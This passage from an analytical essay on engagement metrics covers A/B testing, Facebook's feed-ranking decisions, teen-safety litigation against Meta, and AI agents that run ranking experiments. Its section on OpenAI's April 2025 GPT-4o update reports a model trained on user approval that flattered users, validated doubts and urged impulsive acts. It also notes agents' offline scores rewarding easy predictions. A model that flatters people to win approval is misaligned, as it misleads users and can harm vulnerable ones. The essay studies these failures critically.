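before multipliers, as much as 545,000 likes. Nothing in the reported values separated a furious comment from a kind one. Facebook's staff did work on this later. The titles that Cameron and colleagues list include a note on filtering bullying and engagement bait out of the MSI metric, and a launch note on reducing the influence of angry reactions.

Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's researchers heard much the same from political parties. In an April 2019 report, they described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that it had gone from half negative posts to 80% negative, explicitly because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Changing posts to suit the ranking is adversarial Goodhart,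 and an A/B test on a small share of viewers could hardly have revealed it.

The data scientists traced part of the problem to a term called "downstream MSI". It raised a post in a user's feed if the software predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could rank high for someone who had little interest in it if that person was likely to pass it on to others who would argue about it. In early tests, weakening the term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

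The team then proposed going further. Anna Stepanov, who led it, wrote after a meeting in April 2020 that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea on other content, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, which had begun as a way to make the feed more meaningful, was now also a condition that repairs to the feed had to meet. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal note, describes one such test, intended for crises in countries at risk of violence. For a month, 3% of users in most of those countries would get one of three changes, while another 1% served as controls. The changes were slowing posts that moved quickly from share to share, demoting posts at least two reshares from the original, and removing downstream MSI for all content. Staff planned to judge the changes by their effect on inflammatory posts and misinformation, and also on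 "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

In 2021 Facebook went further for political content and removed all weight on predicted comments and shares when ranking civic posts, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive categories such as politics, the disadvantages of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits. He also said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

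Stone was replying to a bigger claim than the documents support. They contain good evidence that staff believed the change rewarded anger, and that publishers and parties told them so, but no comparison with what would have happened if Facebook had left the ranking alone. Hagey and Horwitz cite an outside analysis in which insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. But that period began before the launch, with the clashes over Catalan separatism in the autumn of 2017, which could easily have caused much of the rise.

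### A demotion that cost too many sessions

In November 2020, Facebook engineers posted the results of a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel reviewed a summary for *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020). The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" in surveys, then moved flagged posts further down the feed.

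The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote. It then tried a second version, which demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

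A broad, gentle demotion would plausibly lose fewer sessions than a narrow, strict one. A small cut in score mostly removes posts that barely made it into the feed, which users would hardly miss. A large cut also removes posts from the top, where the ranker puts those with the highest predicted engagement. Suppose Plaza's strict version removes 80% of 10 million views of flagged posts, while its gentle version removes 30% of 20 million. The strict version removes 8 million views and the gentle version 6 million, but the gentle version mostly removes views of posts with the lowest predicted engagement. Facebook's actual figures aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the benefit it gave up or how many sessions it kept by doing so.

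The decision can be defended. Sessions measure return visits, and in the two-selves model a fall in visits is evidence that people are getting less out of a product. A user may also think a post is bad for the world and still want to read it. The survey question wasn't a neutral measure of value, since Cunningham and colleagues cite former employees who said that Facebook chose it because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

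However, a short-run fall in activity is weak evidence of a lasting one when the change affects quality. Facebook's minimum integrity holdout and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos both produced early results that later reversed. Roose and colleagues don't give the length of the first experiment, so Facebook may have rejected a version that would eventually have made up for the lost activity.

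Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that the company never made a change to the News Feed solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the employees who had talked to the reporters had no authority over decisions. His first statement and the reporters' account could both be true, because the metric at issue was sessions rather than time spent, and sessions may have been one of several considerations. His second statement doesn't affect the written summary, in which the team gave its own reason for changing course.

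### Like counts, teenagers and the courts

In November 2019 Facebook and Instagram introduced Project Daisy, a prototype that hid the number of likes on a post from everyone except its author. It was meant to relieve teenagers' stress about how many likes they get. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper based on internal Meta documents, reports that the company also hoped to improve its reputation. In extensive tests on both platforms, hiding the counts reduced revenue, advertising and engagement metrics, and likes became less important to teenagers.

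The benefit to users was small on the measures available. An internal Instagram study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. How many people would get even that benefit depended on the default setting. In a 2021 document that Massachusetts quoted in its lawsuit against Meta, employees reported that only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the feature on, but 35% left them hidden when they had to switch it off. If the benefit simply scales with the number of people covered, a 2% reduction becomes 0.7% with one default and about 0.014% with the other. (People who seek out the setting may need it more, in which case the gap is narrower.)

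A company that looked at these numbers had a commercial reason to prefer the default that hardly anyone uses. The test results can't show whether anyone at Meta chose a default for that reason. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stop displaying the number of likes on minors' posts as part of a settlement with the states.

That settlement ended one of several cases in which plaintiffs have argued that platforms designed their products to keep young people using them. The cases have produced many allegations, some internal documents and very few findings.

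In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube and had failed to warn of the dangers. It awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used both since childhood. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that her lawyers based the case on the services' design rather than their content. Meta's lawyers blamed her difficult home life, according to Financial Express' *Meta, Google hit with $6M verdict over dangerous designs for kids* (2026), and the company said that nobody can link teenage mental health to a single app. Google said the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it called a streaming platform.

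Some of the evidence concerned retention. Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports an internal Meta document in which 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram requires users to be 13. In another, someone at Meta wrote that to win big with teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". Such documents are good evidence of what people at the company measured and wanted, but weaker evidence of how it decided to launch autoplay or any other single feature. The jury found the companies negligent without having to reconstruct such a decision. The verdict also concerns only one woman, and Meta has appealed, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

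The states' case against Meta ended without a verdict. The states alleged that the company had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, knew of the risks and hid them. The trial opened in Oakland in August 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profits first, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record on safety. Meta settled in the second week for up to $17 billion and changes to its products, and has denied the allegations.

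Under the settlement, teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the limit drops to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps. This condition suggests that Meta's lawyers expected a shorter limit to reduce usage, since otherwise the company would have little reason to make it depend on competitors. A company acting alone may also fear that teenagers will spend the second hour on TikTok, in which case it would lose users without helping them much.

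The trials have produced no finding about TikTok, because it settled with the plaintiff before the first Los Angeles trial, on undisclosed terms, and with both teenagers before the second. Neither jury had to decide whether TikTok weighed a safety feature against growth. The settlements aren't evidence either way, since a company may pay to avoid a bad verdict or just to avoid a trial. Meta settled with the same two teenagers in October 2026, the second of them after jury selection had begun, which left Snap as the only defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and the companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people. The much larger New Mexico awards against Meta, $375 million in March and a $25 billion penalty in October, rest on other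 claims, about child predators, privacy and hate speech.

Internal research also has limits that are easy to miss when a lawyer quotes it. In annotations to a slide deck of Instagram's research on teenagers, Facebook wrote that the results reflected what respondents felt, and that the method couldn't support causal claims about social media and health. Facebook had an obvious interest in saying so, but surveys that ask people how an app affects them do have this limitation. The Project Daisy tests don't, because they compared people who had the feature with people who didn't.

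### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a company following its A/B test despite a warning. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

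OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published the same week, goes through the checks that the update had passed.

| Check before launch | Result for the April update |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mainly for malicious use and high-stakes topics | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
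| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Tests for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results were positive, but a few testers were uneasy, mostly about tone and style. OpenAI launched because of the users' results and later called this the wrong decision.

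Training made the model sycophantic, and selection then failed to reject it. OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including changes to the model's memory of past conversations, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the usual assumption that the effects of separate changes can be added together failed.

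Users' immediate approval entered the process twice, first as a reward in training and then as a metric in the A/B test. If flattery earns more thumbs-up ratings, training on those ratings produces more flattery, and an A/B test that counts the same ratings will score the result as an improvement. The test could still have caught a model that users disliked, but it was poorly suited to detecting one that pleased them too much. The testers who talked to the model at length were the only check that didn't depend on user ratings or on tests for problems someone had already anticipated.

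OpenAI promised that its launch reviews would treat behaviour such as sycophancy, hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. How much that helps depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. If it counts how often people return, someone who comes back every day to a chatbot that agrees with them will look very satisfied.

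*OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* (The Decoder, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that daily and weekly return rates had become the decisive measures of ChatGPT's success. According to this account, an internal team warned that a ChatGPT update was sycophantic, but managers overrode the team because they prioritised engagement metrics. OpenAI's milder account is that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that it based the launch on signals that users liked the model. In both accounts someone raised a concern and was overruled, but the accounts differ on how specific the concern was and why it was overruled. OpenAI hasn't published the A/B results, so outsiders can't check whether the test showed a gain in return visits or only in ratings.

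GPT-4o's problems also began before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, write that OpenAI's leaders began getting puzzling emails in March from people who described incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article syndicated by Mint, reports that OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices in millions of head-to-head comparisons, and that people inside the company credited the model with big jumps in daily users. The rollback reversed the April update but not the earlier ones, and the article reports that GPT-4o was still sycophantic afterward.

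The April update was fully live for about three days, so it can't be responsible for most of what people attribute to GPT-4o over the year. The New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder. Collected cases like these don't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis and how often it talked to someone who was already in one. Some users report the opposite effect, including a man who told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, but it could bring out test results that would settle some of these questions.

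### When companies accepted less engagement

Companies sometimes launch changes that lower an engagement metric. In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos to maximise a combination of clicks and watch time, rather than clicks alone. Clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term, according to an account from YouTube that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Suppose 10% of viewers click on a video with a lurid title but give up after half a minute, while 6% click on a plainer video and watch it for four minutes. For every hundred people who see each title, the first video gets 10 clicks and 5 minutes of viewing, and the second gets 6 clicks and 24 minutes. A team with a click target would promote the first. Viewers click because of what the title promises, but how long they watch depends at least partly on whether the video delivers it.

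YouTube still traded one engagement metric for another, and watch time has its own faults, as the two-selves model shows. The public account comes from YouTube itself, which gave no effect sizes and told the story years later, when it knew the decision had worked. The decision is a good example of a company accepting fewer clicks, but poor evidence that a company would accept fewer returning users.

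The 2018 MSI launch followed the same pattern. Zuckerberg presented the fall in time spent as a sacrifice, and it was one. But the number of daily users mostly rose, and staff had launched the change partly because they feared losing users. Both cases fit Tom Cunningham's argument that platform leaders will trade engagement for long-run retention.

Stepanov's memo fits it less well. The limit she attributed to Zuckerberg was a loss of MSI, which is an engagement metric. He may have believed that comments between friends kept people coming back, in which case he was protecting retention through a proxy. MSI may instead have become a goal in itself, with teams working towards it and nobody checking each time whether a loss of MSI would lead any users to leave. Her account of the meeting is consistent with both readings.

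Separating the retention explanation from real concern for users would require a launch that a company expected to lower retention permanently. The closest cases all involve some other pressure. A few days after the 2020 US election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to news publishers' quality scores, which made mainstream outlets more prominent and highly partisan pages less so. Staff asked to keep the "nicer news feed", even though nobody knew how it would affect time spent. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of the work, said Facebook had never planned to make the emergency changes permanent. The company later stopped using predicted comments and shares to boost political posts, after user surveys and months of criticism over the attack on the US Capitol. Meta's limits for teenagers came out of a lawsuit.

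OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o is the closest example of a company giving up returning users to reduce harm. OpenAI tried to withdraw the model in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers after users protested. It withdrew the model for good in February 2026, partly because officials found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to people briefed on the decision. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it on a given day, and a judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and a killing. The model's most attached users badly wanted to keep it, but OpenAI had fewer returning users to lose than in August, when it backed down.

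## What changes when AI agents propose and judge the experiments?

In the launches at Facebook, YouTube and OpenAI, people thought up the change, read the results and decided what to do. During 2026, several large platforms handed parts of that work to AI agents, language models that can write code, run other software and work on a task over many steps. The fullest account, *AgentX* (Lao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou and describes a system that takes a ranking change from idea to test result, then uses the result to choose the next idea.

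### Once round the loop

AgentX's launch cycle has four stages:

1. An agent receives a goal, such as more watch time without fewer videos shown. It searches past launch reviews, notes on the ranking code, user data and research papers, and proposes up to five changes. Another agent rejects duplicates, ideas that need missing data and ideas that clash with a running test. People approve the survivors.
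2. A coding agent writes the change behind a switch that is off by default, checks that every data field it uses exists, and does a trial run.
3. A person creates the A/B test. Agents configure it, find free traffic, read the daily results and return a verdict of keep, extend or discard. To earn a "keep", the main metric must show a statistically significant gain above a minimum size.
4. The system stores each failure with its cause, so that later rounds avoid it. A separate process rewrites the agents' own instructions and keeps a rewrite only if it does better on replayed tasks.

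In one of Kuaishou's examples, the agents went through this loop twice. They proposed a bonus based on a score P for what people do after watching a video, such as sharing, saving or replaying it. The first version multiplied each video's ranking score by 1 + βP, where β is a fixed weight. Watch time rose by 0.021%, too little to distinguish from chance, and the number of active devices fell by 0.023%. The evaluating agent concluded that P was noisy because people also share and replay bait. The second version replaced P with max(P − τ, 0), so only scores above a threshold τ earned a bonus. It also varied β with how active the user was and started from a base score aimed at watch time. With these changes, watch time rose by 0.071% and the guardrail metrics for user experience held steady.

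Lao and colleagues call the threshold a quality gate, but the published formula can't separate bait from good videos, because it applies the threshold to the same score that bait inflates. If τ is 0.5, a bait video with a P of 0.9 gets a bonus of 0.4, and a good video with a P of 0.6 gets 0.1. The bait's bonus is now four times as large as the good video's, up from 1.5 times before the change. The agents changed three things at once, so the gain may have come from the new base score instead. The results don't suggest that the change harmed anyone, but the agents stored the explanation as a lesson for later rounds.

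For three weeks, three copies of AgentX worked on Kuaishou's main feed and its local-services section. They produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review, 100 reached an A/B test and 10 did well enough to launch. Eight of the ten were for the main feed and together raised the time users spent in the app by 0.561%. The other two brought in more than 100 million yuan a year in revenue.

If the 0.561% is the sum of eight measured gains, the winner's curse has probably inflated it. But chance is unlikely to explain most of the ten launches, because a hundred useless changes would produce only two or three significant gains at the usual 5% threshold.

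Each copy of AgentX added 3.7 times as much app time per week as an engineer because it tested more ideas, running about 12 experiments at once compared with an engineer's 1.5. Its individual ideas were worse. Only 2.7% were good enough to launch, compared with 5.1% of the engineers' ideas, and each launch added roughly a third as much app time as an engineer's.

### A guardrail that a large gain can pass

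Kuaishou's guardrails differ between parts of the business. The system combines several business objectives into a single "exchange score", so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. Most thresholds serve as warnings. A moderate deterioration sends the change to human review, where a large enough gain can justify an exception, but a severe one blocks the launch.

Suppose the score gives time in the app a weight of 1 and the number of returning users a weight of 3. A change that raises time by 0.5% and lowers returning users by 0.1% scores 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. A strict limit of 0.05% on lost users would block it. Under Kuaishou's design, it could go ahead if the loss doesn't count as severe and the reviewers agree.

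The design prevents severe damage to the metrics it covers, and it avoids rejecting good changes because of noise. With twenty independent guardrails and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, a harmless change would set off at least one alarm 64% of the time. But the design also lets the company keep trading one metric for another at rates it chooses, and those trades don't account for harms that no metric records. Lao and colleagues don't report how many of the hundred tests set off a guardrail or how many of the ten launches needed an exception, so outsiders can't tell how strict the system is in practice.

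Automation also increases the total loss that a per-launch limit allows over a year, because there are more launches. Suppose a company lets each launch reduce its returning users by up to 0.05%. At the rates Kuaishou reports, an engineer produces about four launchable changes a year and one copy of AgentX about 57. If all of them launched, the company could lose up to 0.2% of its returning users from the engineer's changes and 2.9% from the agent's without breaking the limit. Actual losses could be zero, but a limit that was strict enough for human engineers may be too loose for agents.

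### Where other systems leave the decision to people

Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *AutoLR*, describe a more restricted system at NetEase, which runs a community app for gamers. Its agents read research, argue over proposals, write code, train the model and score it on stored data. Engineers then choose which candidates go into an A/B test, and a launch review decides on release. The agents' objective is a weighted sum of offline click and watch-time measures. A candidate that worsens any guardrail metric beyond its limit is rejected, however good its score.

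AutoLR completed 1,586 offline evaluations, and nine launch reviews recorded gains with real users. The archive doesn't show how many candidates engineers tested to get those nine, so nobody can calculate a success rate. It has detailed guardrail results for only part of one feed and none for the other. These results show that guardrails blocked some high-scoring candidates, but not how often this happened overall.

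A second Kuaishou system, for shopping recommendations, gives people less to decide. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, let the agent design a strategy, test it on 10% of traffic, study the result and test a revised version. People can stop a strategy that threatens the technical system, but they don't edit strategies or judge their benefits. The agent compares strategies by their utility,

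U = Σ w × Δ(core metric) − λ × Σ w × max(0, −Δ(guardrail)),

where each Δ is a measured percentage change, discounted for uncertainty, and each w is a weight. A falling guardrail costs λ times its weighted loss, and a rising one earns nothing. The agent's second strategy raised the value of goods sold by 2.566% and lowered four guardrails by a combined 1.370 percentage points. With every weight set to 1 and no discounting, its utility is +1.20 if λ is 1 and −0.17 if λ is 2. A single setting can decide whether such a trade counts as progress.

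After five rounds in eight days, the agent's final strategy raised sales by 4.829% (95% confidence interval 2.38% to 7.27%). A human expert's strategy raised them by 2.679% (−0.22% to 5.58%) after 14 days of tuning. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for the difference runs from about −1.6 to 5.9 percentage points, so the test doesn't show that the agent did better. All four guardrail metrics rose under the agent's final strategy, but every interval includes zero. The system stores both failed and successful strategies and uses them to plan the next one.

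YouTube's agents can also change the objective of its learned ranker by rewriting the reward it is trained on. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that proposes changes and scores them offline, and another that picks the best for live tests and stops unpromising tests. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. One rewritten reward added a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site, and raised an unnamed YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% (0.02% to 0.08%).

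*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes how agents at Meta improved the model that ranks search suggestions. The agents tried 1,097 variants offline and kept 325 changes. People then ran one A/B test of the resulting model, which increased the number of searches by 0.23%, plus or minus 0.15 percentage points, but also made suggestions slower to appear. Li and colleagues note that an agent pursuing only ranking quality doesn't reveal such a trade-off on its own.

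| System | What agents do | Main objective | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentX | Everything from ideas to a verdict on the A/B test | Watch time and other business metrics | Which ideas to test, when to widen a rollout, what to do about flagged losses |
| AutoLR | Everything from ideas to offline results | Offline clicks and watch time | Which candidates to test and launch |
| A/B Agent | Strategies, repeated live tests and the judgement of benefits | Sales, minus a guardrail penalty | Whether a strategy is technically safe |
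| YouTube's agents | Proposals, training and live tests | Unnamed company metrics | The initial idea and the final review |
| Meta's search agents | Code changes and offline tests | Predictions of clicks and later actions | The objective, the final review and the A/B test |

Meta keeps people more closely involved in the work on its advertising models. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an engineer can approve, change or stop the work at the end of every stage. Meta (2026) also describes a Ranking Engineer Agent that plans experiments within a computing budget that engineers approve, and engineers make the final decisions. *CORAL* (2026) describes an agent that works in a continuous loop with a recommender, and notes that such systems have received comparatively little attention.

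### More ideas, the same users

Agents ease one limit on human-run testing, the supply of ideas. Wang and colleagues report about 100 experiments a week with agents, up from one to ten by hand. Early users of Meta's advertising agent produced five proposals in the time they previously took to produce one.

Agents' ideas may be less varied than their number suggests. In *AutoRSE* (2026), agents improved on strong recommendation algorithms in five of six offline tasks, but rarely changed the core algorithm. YouTube's agents tended to try a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11, until engineers told them to try bolder changes.

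Every idea that reaches a live test also needs users. In the earlier Plaza example, the best of twenty variants truly raised days active by 0.26%. Suppose agents supply 200 variants per round and Plaza spreads the same users over all of them. Each group is a tenth of its former size, so the standard deviation of the measurement error rises from 0.2% to 0.63%. Plaza then picks its winner mostly by luck, and the true gain falls. It does better if it first scores the 200 variants offline and tests only the twenty with the highest scores. The last row of the table assumes a correlation of 0.3 between the offline score and the true effect.

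| Variants proposed | Variants tested on users | Winner's true gain | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.26% | +14% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.17% | +9% |
| 200 | Best 20 by offline score | 0.35% | +19% |

A large platform can partly escape this limit by putting each user in several tests at once, but two tests can't set the same parameter to different values for the same user. At Kuaishou, such conflicts accounted for 64.7% of the 268 rejected ideas, or about 173, which is more than reached a test.

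As ideas multiply, selection therefore depends more on offline scores. Meta put its 325 accepted changes through a single live test, so users' reactions during the campaign could justify rejecting the whole package but couldn't show which changes were bad. A flawed offline score can also misdirect the whole search. An earlier version of Meta's system used a click measure that rewarded easy predictions, and its offline gains did not reliably carry over to users. Engineers noticed the problem and replaced the measure.

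Noise affects offline selection too. Meta's agents kept a change if it beat a comparison run by 0.0005 on the prediction-error score. The team set this threshold at the average difference between earlier runs made to measure training noise. If those runs were identical apart from chance and their differences were roughly normal, a useless change would pass about 21% of the time. The agents accepted 325 changes, or 29.6% of those they tested, so many of the acceptances could be due to chance, although the final model did improve both offline and in the live test.

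AutoLR had a similar problem because it could make a candidate its new baseline after one good offline run, and the option to adjust the threshold for noise was off. Zhang, Chen and Xiao call the result a "KEEP ratchet", in which lucky results accumulate and look like progress. They consider wasted trials the immediate risk, since engineers still control live tests and launches.

Agents are also less limited than people by memory of past tests. Engineers leave and old reports sit unread, but an agent can search hundreds of past experiments before proposing a new one. This saves users from repeated bad tests, but it can also preserve mistakes. Even a well-powered test misses some real effects, and AgentX stores inconclusive results among the warnings for later rounds. Those warnings may deter an agent from retrying a good idea, while a person who had forgotten the first test might have tried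 it again.

AI agents have made trials cheaper mainly by reducing labour. AutoLR's language models cost 3 to 4 yuan per round, and YouTube's cost about $20,000 over six months. Training the rankers is still expensive. Meta's search campaign used roughly 360,000 GPU hours, or nearly 290 per completed run.

An agent can read a test result in seconds, but it can't make users react sooner. A/B Agent's rounds lasted one or two days each, and every AgentX result came within three weeks. Bing's deliberately worse search results looked like an improvement for the first three days. An agent that plans its next test from a two-day result may complete several rounds before the first change's lasting effect appears.

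None of the five systems in the table reports a direct measure of user value, such as whether people were glad of the time they spent. YouTube comes closest, because Wang and colleagues list survey responses among roughly 100 signals that could go into the reward, but they don't name the metrics behind their online results. AgentX has guardrails for user experience, tracks the variety of users' interests, and treats shares and replays as signs of lasting value, but these are still records of behaviour. NetEase reports viewing time, views and the share of users who consume content, and A/B Agent's guardrails are watch time, sales and orders.

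Meta's extra searches are as hard to interpret as Bing's were. Later actions at Meta also moved in a positive direction, which suggests but doesn't prove that search became more useful. These papers contain no evidence that the automated launches harmed users, but the reported gains in time, sales and searches don't show that users were better off. Kuaishou's main-feed launches each raised app time by about 0.07%, so a survey probably couldn't detect the effect of a single launch on users.

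## How can launch criteria stop an engagement gain from being enough?

If Plaza launches whatever raises days active, it will launch a change that also makes people's feeds worse as long as the gain looks real. Companies usually prevent this by looking for the largest gain only among changes that do little or no harm to their guardrail metrics.

*Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* sets this out for advertising auctions, and the same formulas work for a feed. To avoid rewarding lucky estimates, the company ranks variants by a lower confidence bound on the main effect,

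L(v) = Δ(v) − z × SE(v),

where Δ(v) is the estimated effect of variant v, SE(v) is its standard error, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. If L(v) is above zero, the variant has passed a superiority test, meaning that its gain is statistically significant. The company then restricts its choice to a feasible set,

F = {v : G_k(v) ≥ −τ_k for every guardrail k},

where G_k(v) is the change in guardrail k and τ_k is the tolerance, the largest fall the company will accept. It picks the variant in F with the highest L(v). If no variant in F has a positive L(v), the current product stays.

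Companies often set tolerances according to what they can measure. In the auction paper, clicks may fall by up to 3% but conversions, such as purchases, by up to 10%, because conversions are rare (391 in a week of data). A company that sets tolerances this way allows larger harms when they are harder to detect.

### One decision under three rules

Suppose Plaza has tested three versions of its reply change, each on a million users. The standard error is 0.08% for days active and 0.05% for Plaza's guardrail, the average quality score of the posts people saw. Plaza allows quality to fall by at most 0.2%, and requires the lower bound on the change in quality to stay above −0.2%. This is stricter than the rule in the auction paper, which checks the estimated change in each guardrail.

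| Variant | Days active | Lower bound | Quality | Lower bound | Days active + 0.5 × quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.40% | +0.27% | −0.45% | −0.53% | +0.175 |
| B | +0.30% | +0.17% | −0.15% | −0.23% | +0.225 |
| C | +0.22% | +0.09% | −0.05% | −0.13% | +0.195 |

A team that looks only at engagement launches A, while a team that uses the weighted sum in the last column launches B. Under the hard guardrail, only C qualifies.

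The weighted sum depends on a weight that can't be determined from the data. Plaza would launch A if the weight on quality were below one third, and C if it were above 0.8. The weighted sum also lets a large enough gain make up for a loss, as Kuaishou's exchange score in *AgentX* does. A would have won under the weighted sum if it had raised days active by 0.6%, whereas the hard guardrail rules A out however large its gain.

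B's estimated loss of 0.15% is within the hard guardrail's tolerance, so B fails only because the estimate is uncertain. With four times as many users, the same estimate would have a lower bound of −0.19% and B would pass.

### Why "no significant harm" is not evidence of no harm

The check that B failed is a non-inferiority test. It starts by assuming that the guardrail has fallen by the full tolerance, and a change passes only if the data make that implausible. Many companies use a weaker check, which a change fails only if the guardrail has fallen by a statistically significant amount.

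Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, criticise this practice. They work at Meta and write about "neutral" launches, such as code migrations, which aren't meant to move any metric. Most experimentation platforms, they report, treat such a launch as safe if its confidence interval contains zero. That makes the check too lenient when data are scarce and too strict when data are plentiful. The numbers for Plaza, with its tolerance of 0.2%, show how far the two tests can diverge:

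| Standard error | True change in quality | Chance of passing "no significant harm" | Chance of passing non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (small test) | −0.5% | 76% | 1% |
| 0.4% (small test) | 0 | 98% | 13% |
| 0.02% (very large test) | −0.1% | Under 1% | Over 99% |

In the first row, a change that does two and a half times the permitted damage usually passes, and a team that wanted it to pass would have the best chance with a small test. GrowthBook, which sells testing software, lists not shipping on flat results among the principles Ron Kohavi presented in one of its webinars.

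The second row explains why companies are reluctant to switch. A small non-inferiority test stops most harmless changes too, and Alcain and colleagues say that practitioners frequently give up on such tests because they need so many users. They propose a different score, the expected loss,

expected loss = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s),

where m is the measured change, s is its standard error, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. It equals the chance that the change does harm times the average size of the harm if it does. For a measured change of exactly zero it comes to about 0.4 × s, so a noisier test gets a worse score. The company blocks a launch above one threshold and sends it to reviewers above a lower one.

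In 17 past experiments, a blocking threshold of 1% matched every decision by an expert committee, which had approved 14 launches and refused three. When Alcain and colleagues left out each experiment in turn and used the others to predict the committee's decision on it, they correctly predicted all 14 approvals and two of the three refusals. These results only measure agreement with the committee, and it is not known whether its decisions were right.

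Medical researchers know well that anything that blurs the difference between the two groups makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a treatment non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The same thing happens on a platform when most people in the test never encounter the change. If a tenth of Plaza's users open an altered page, a 2% fall in quality for them shows up as a 0.2% fall across all users. The test should count only people who reached that page or, in the control group, would have reached it.

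### Spotify's rule and Airbnb's

Spotify has published a complete decision rule. According to Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, its testing platform recommends a launch only if all of the following hold:

- At least one success metric has improved significantly.
- Every guardrail metric has passed a non-inferiority test.
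- No metric has got significantly worse. This covers the success metrics, the guardrails and some extra metrics, such as the share of users whose app crashes.
- No check on the experiment itself has failed, such as whether the groups have the sizes they should.

The ban on significant falls means that the tolerance allows for noise, but a team can't use it to accept a fall it has detected. In the last row of the table above, quality falls by 0.1%, which is within Plaza's limit, and the change passes the non-inferiority test. Spotify's rule would still stop it, because the test is large enough to detect the fall.

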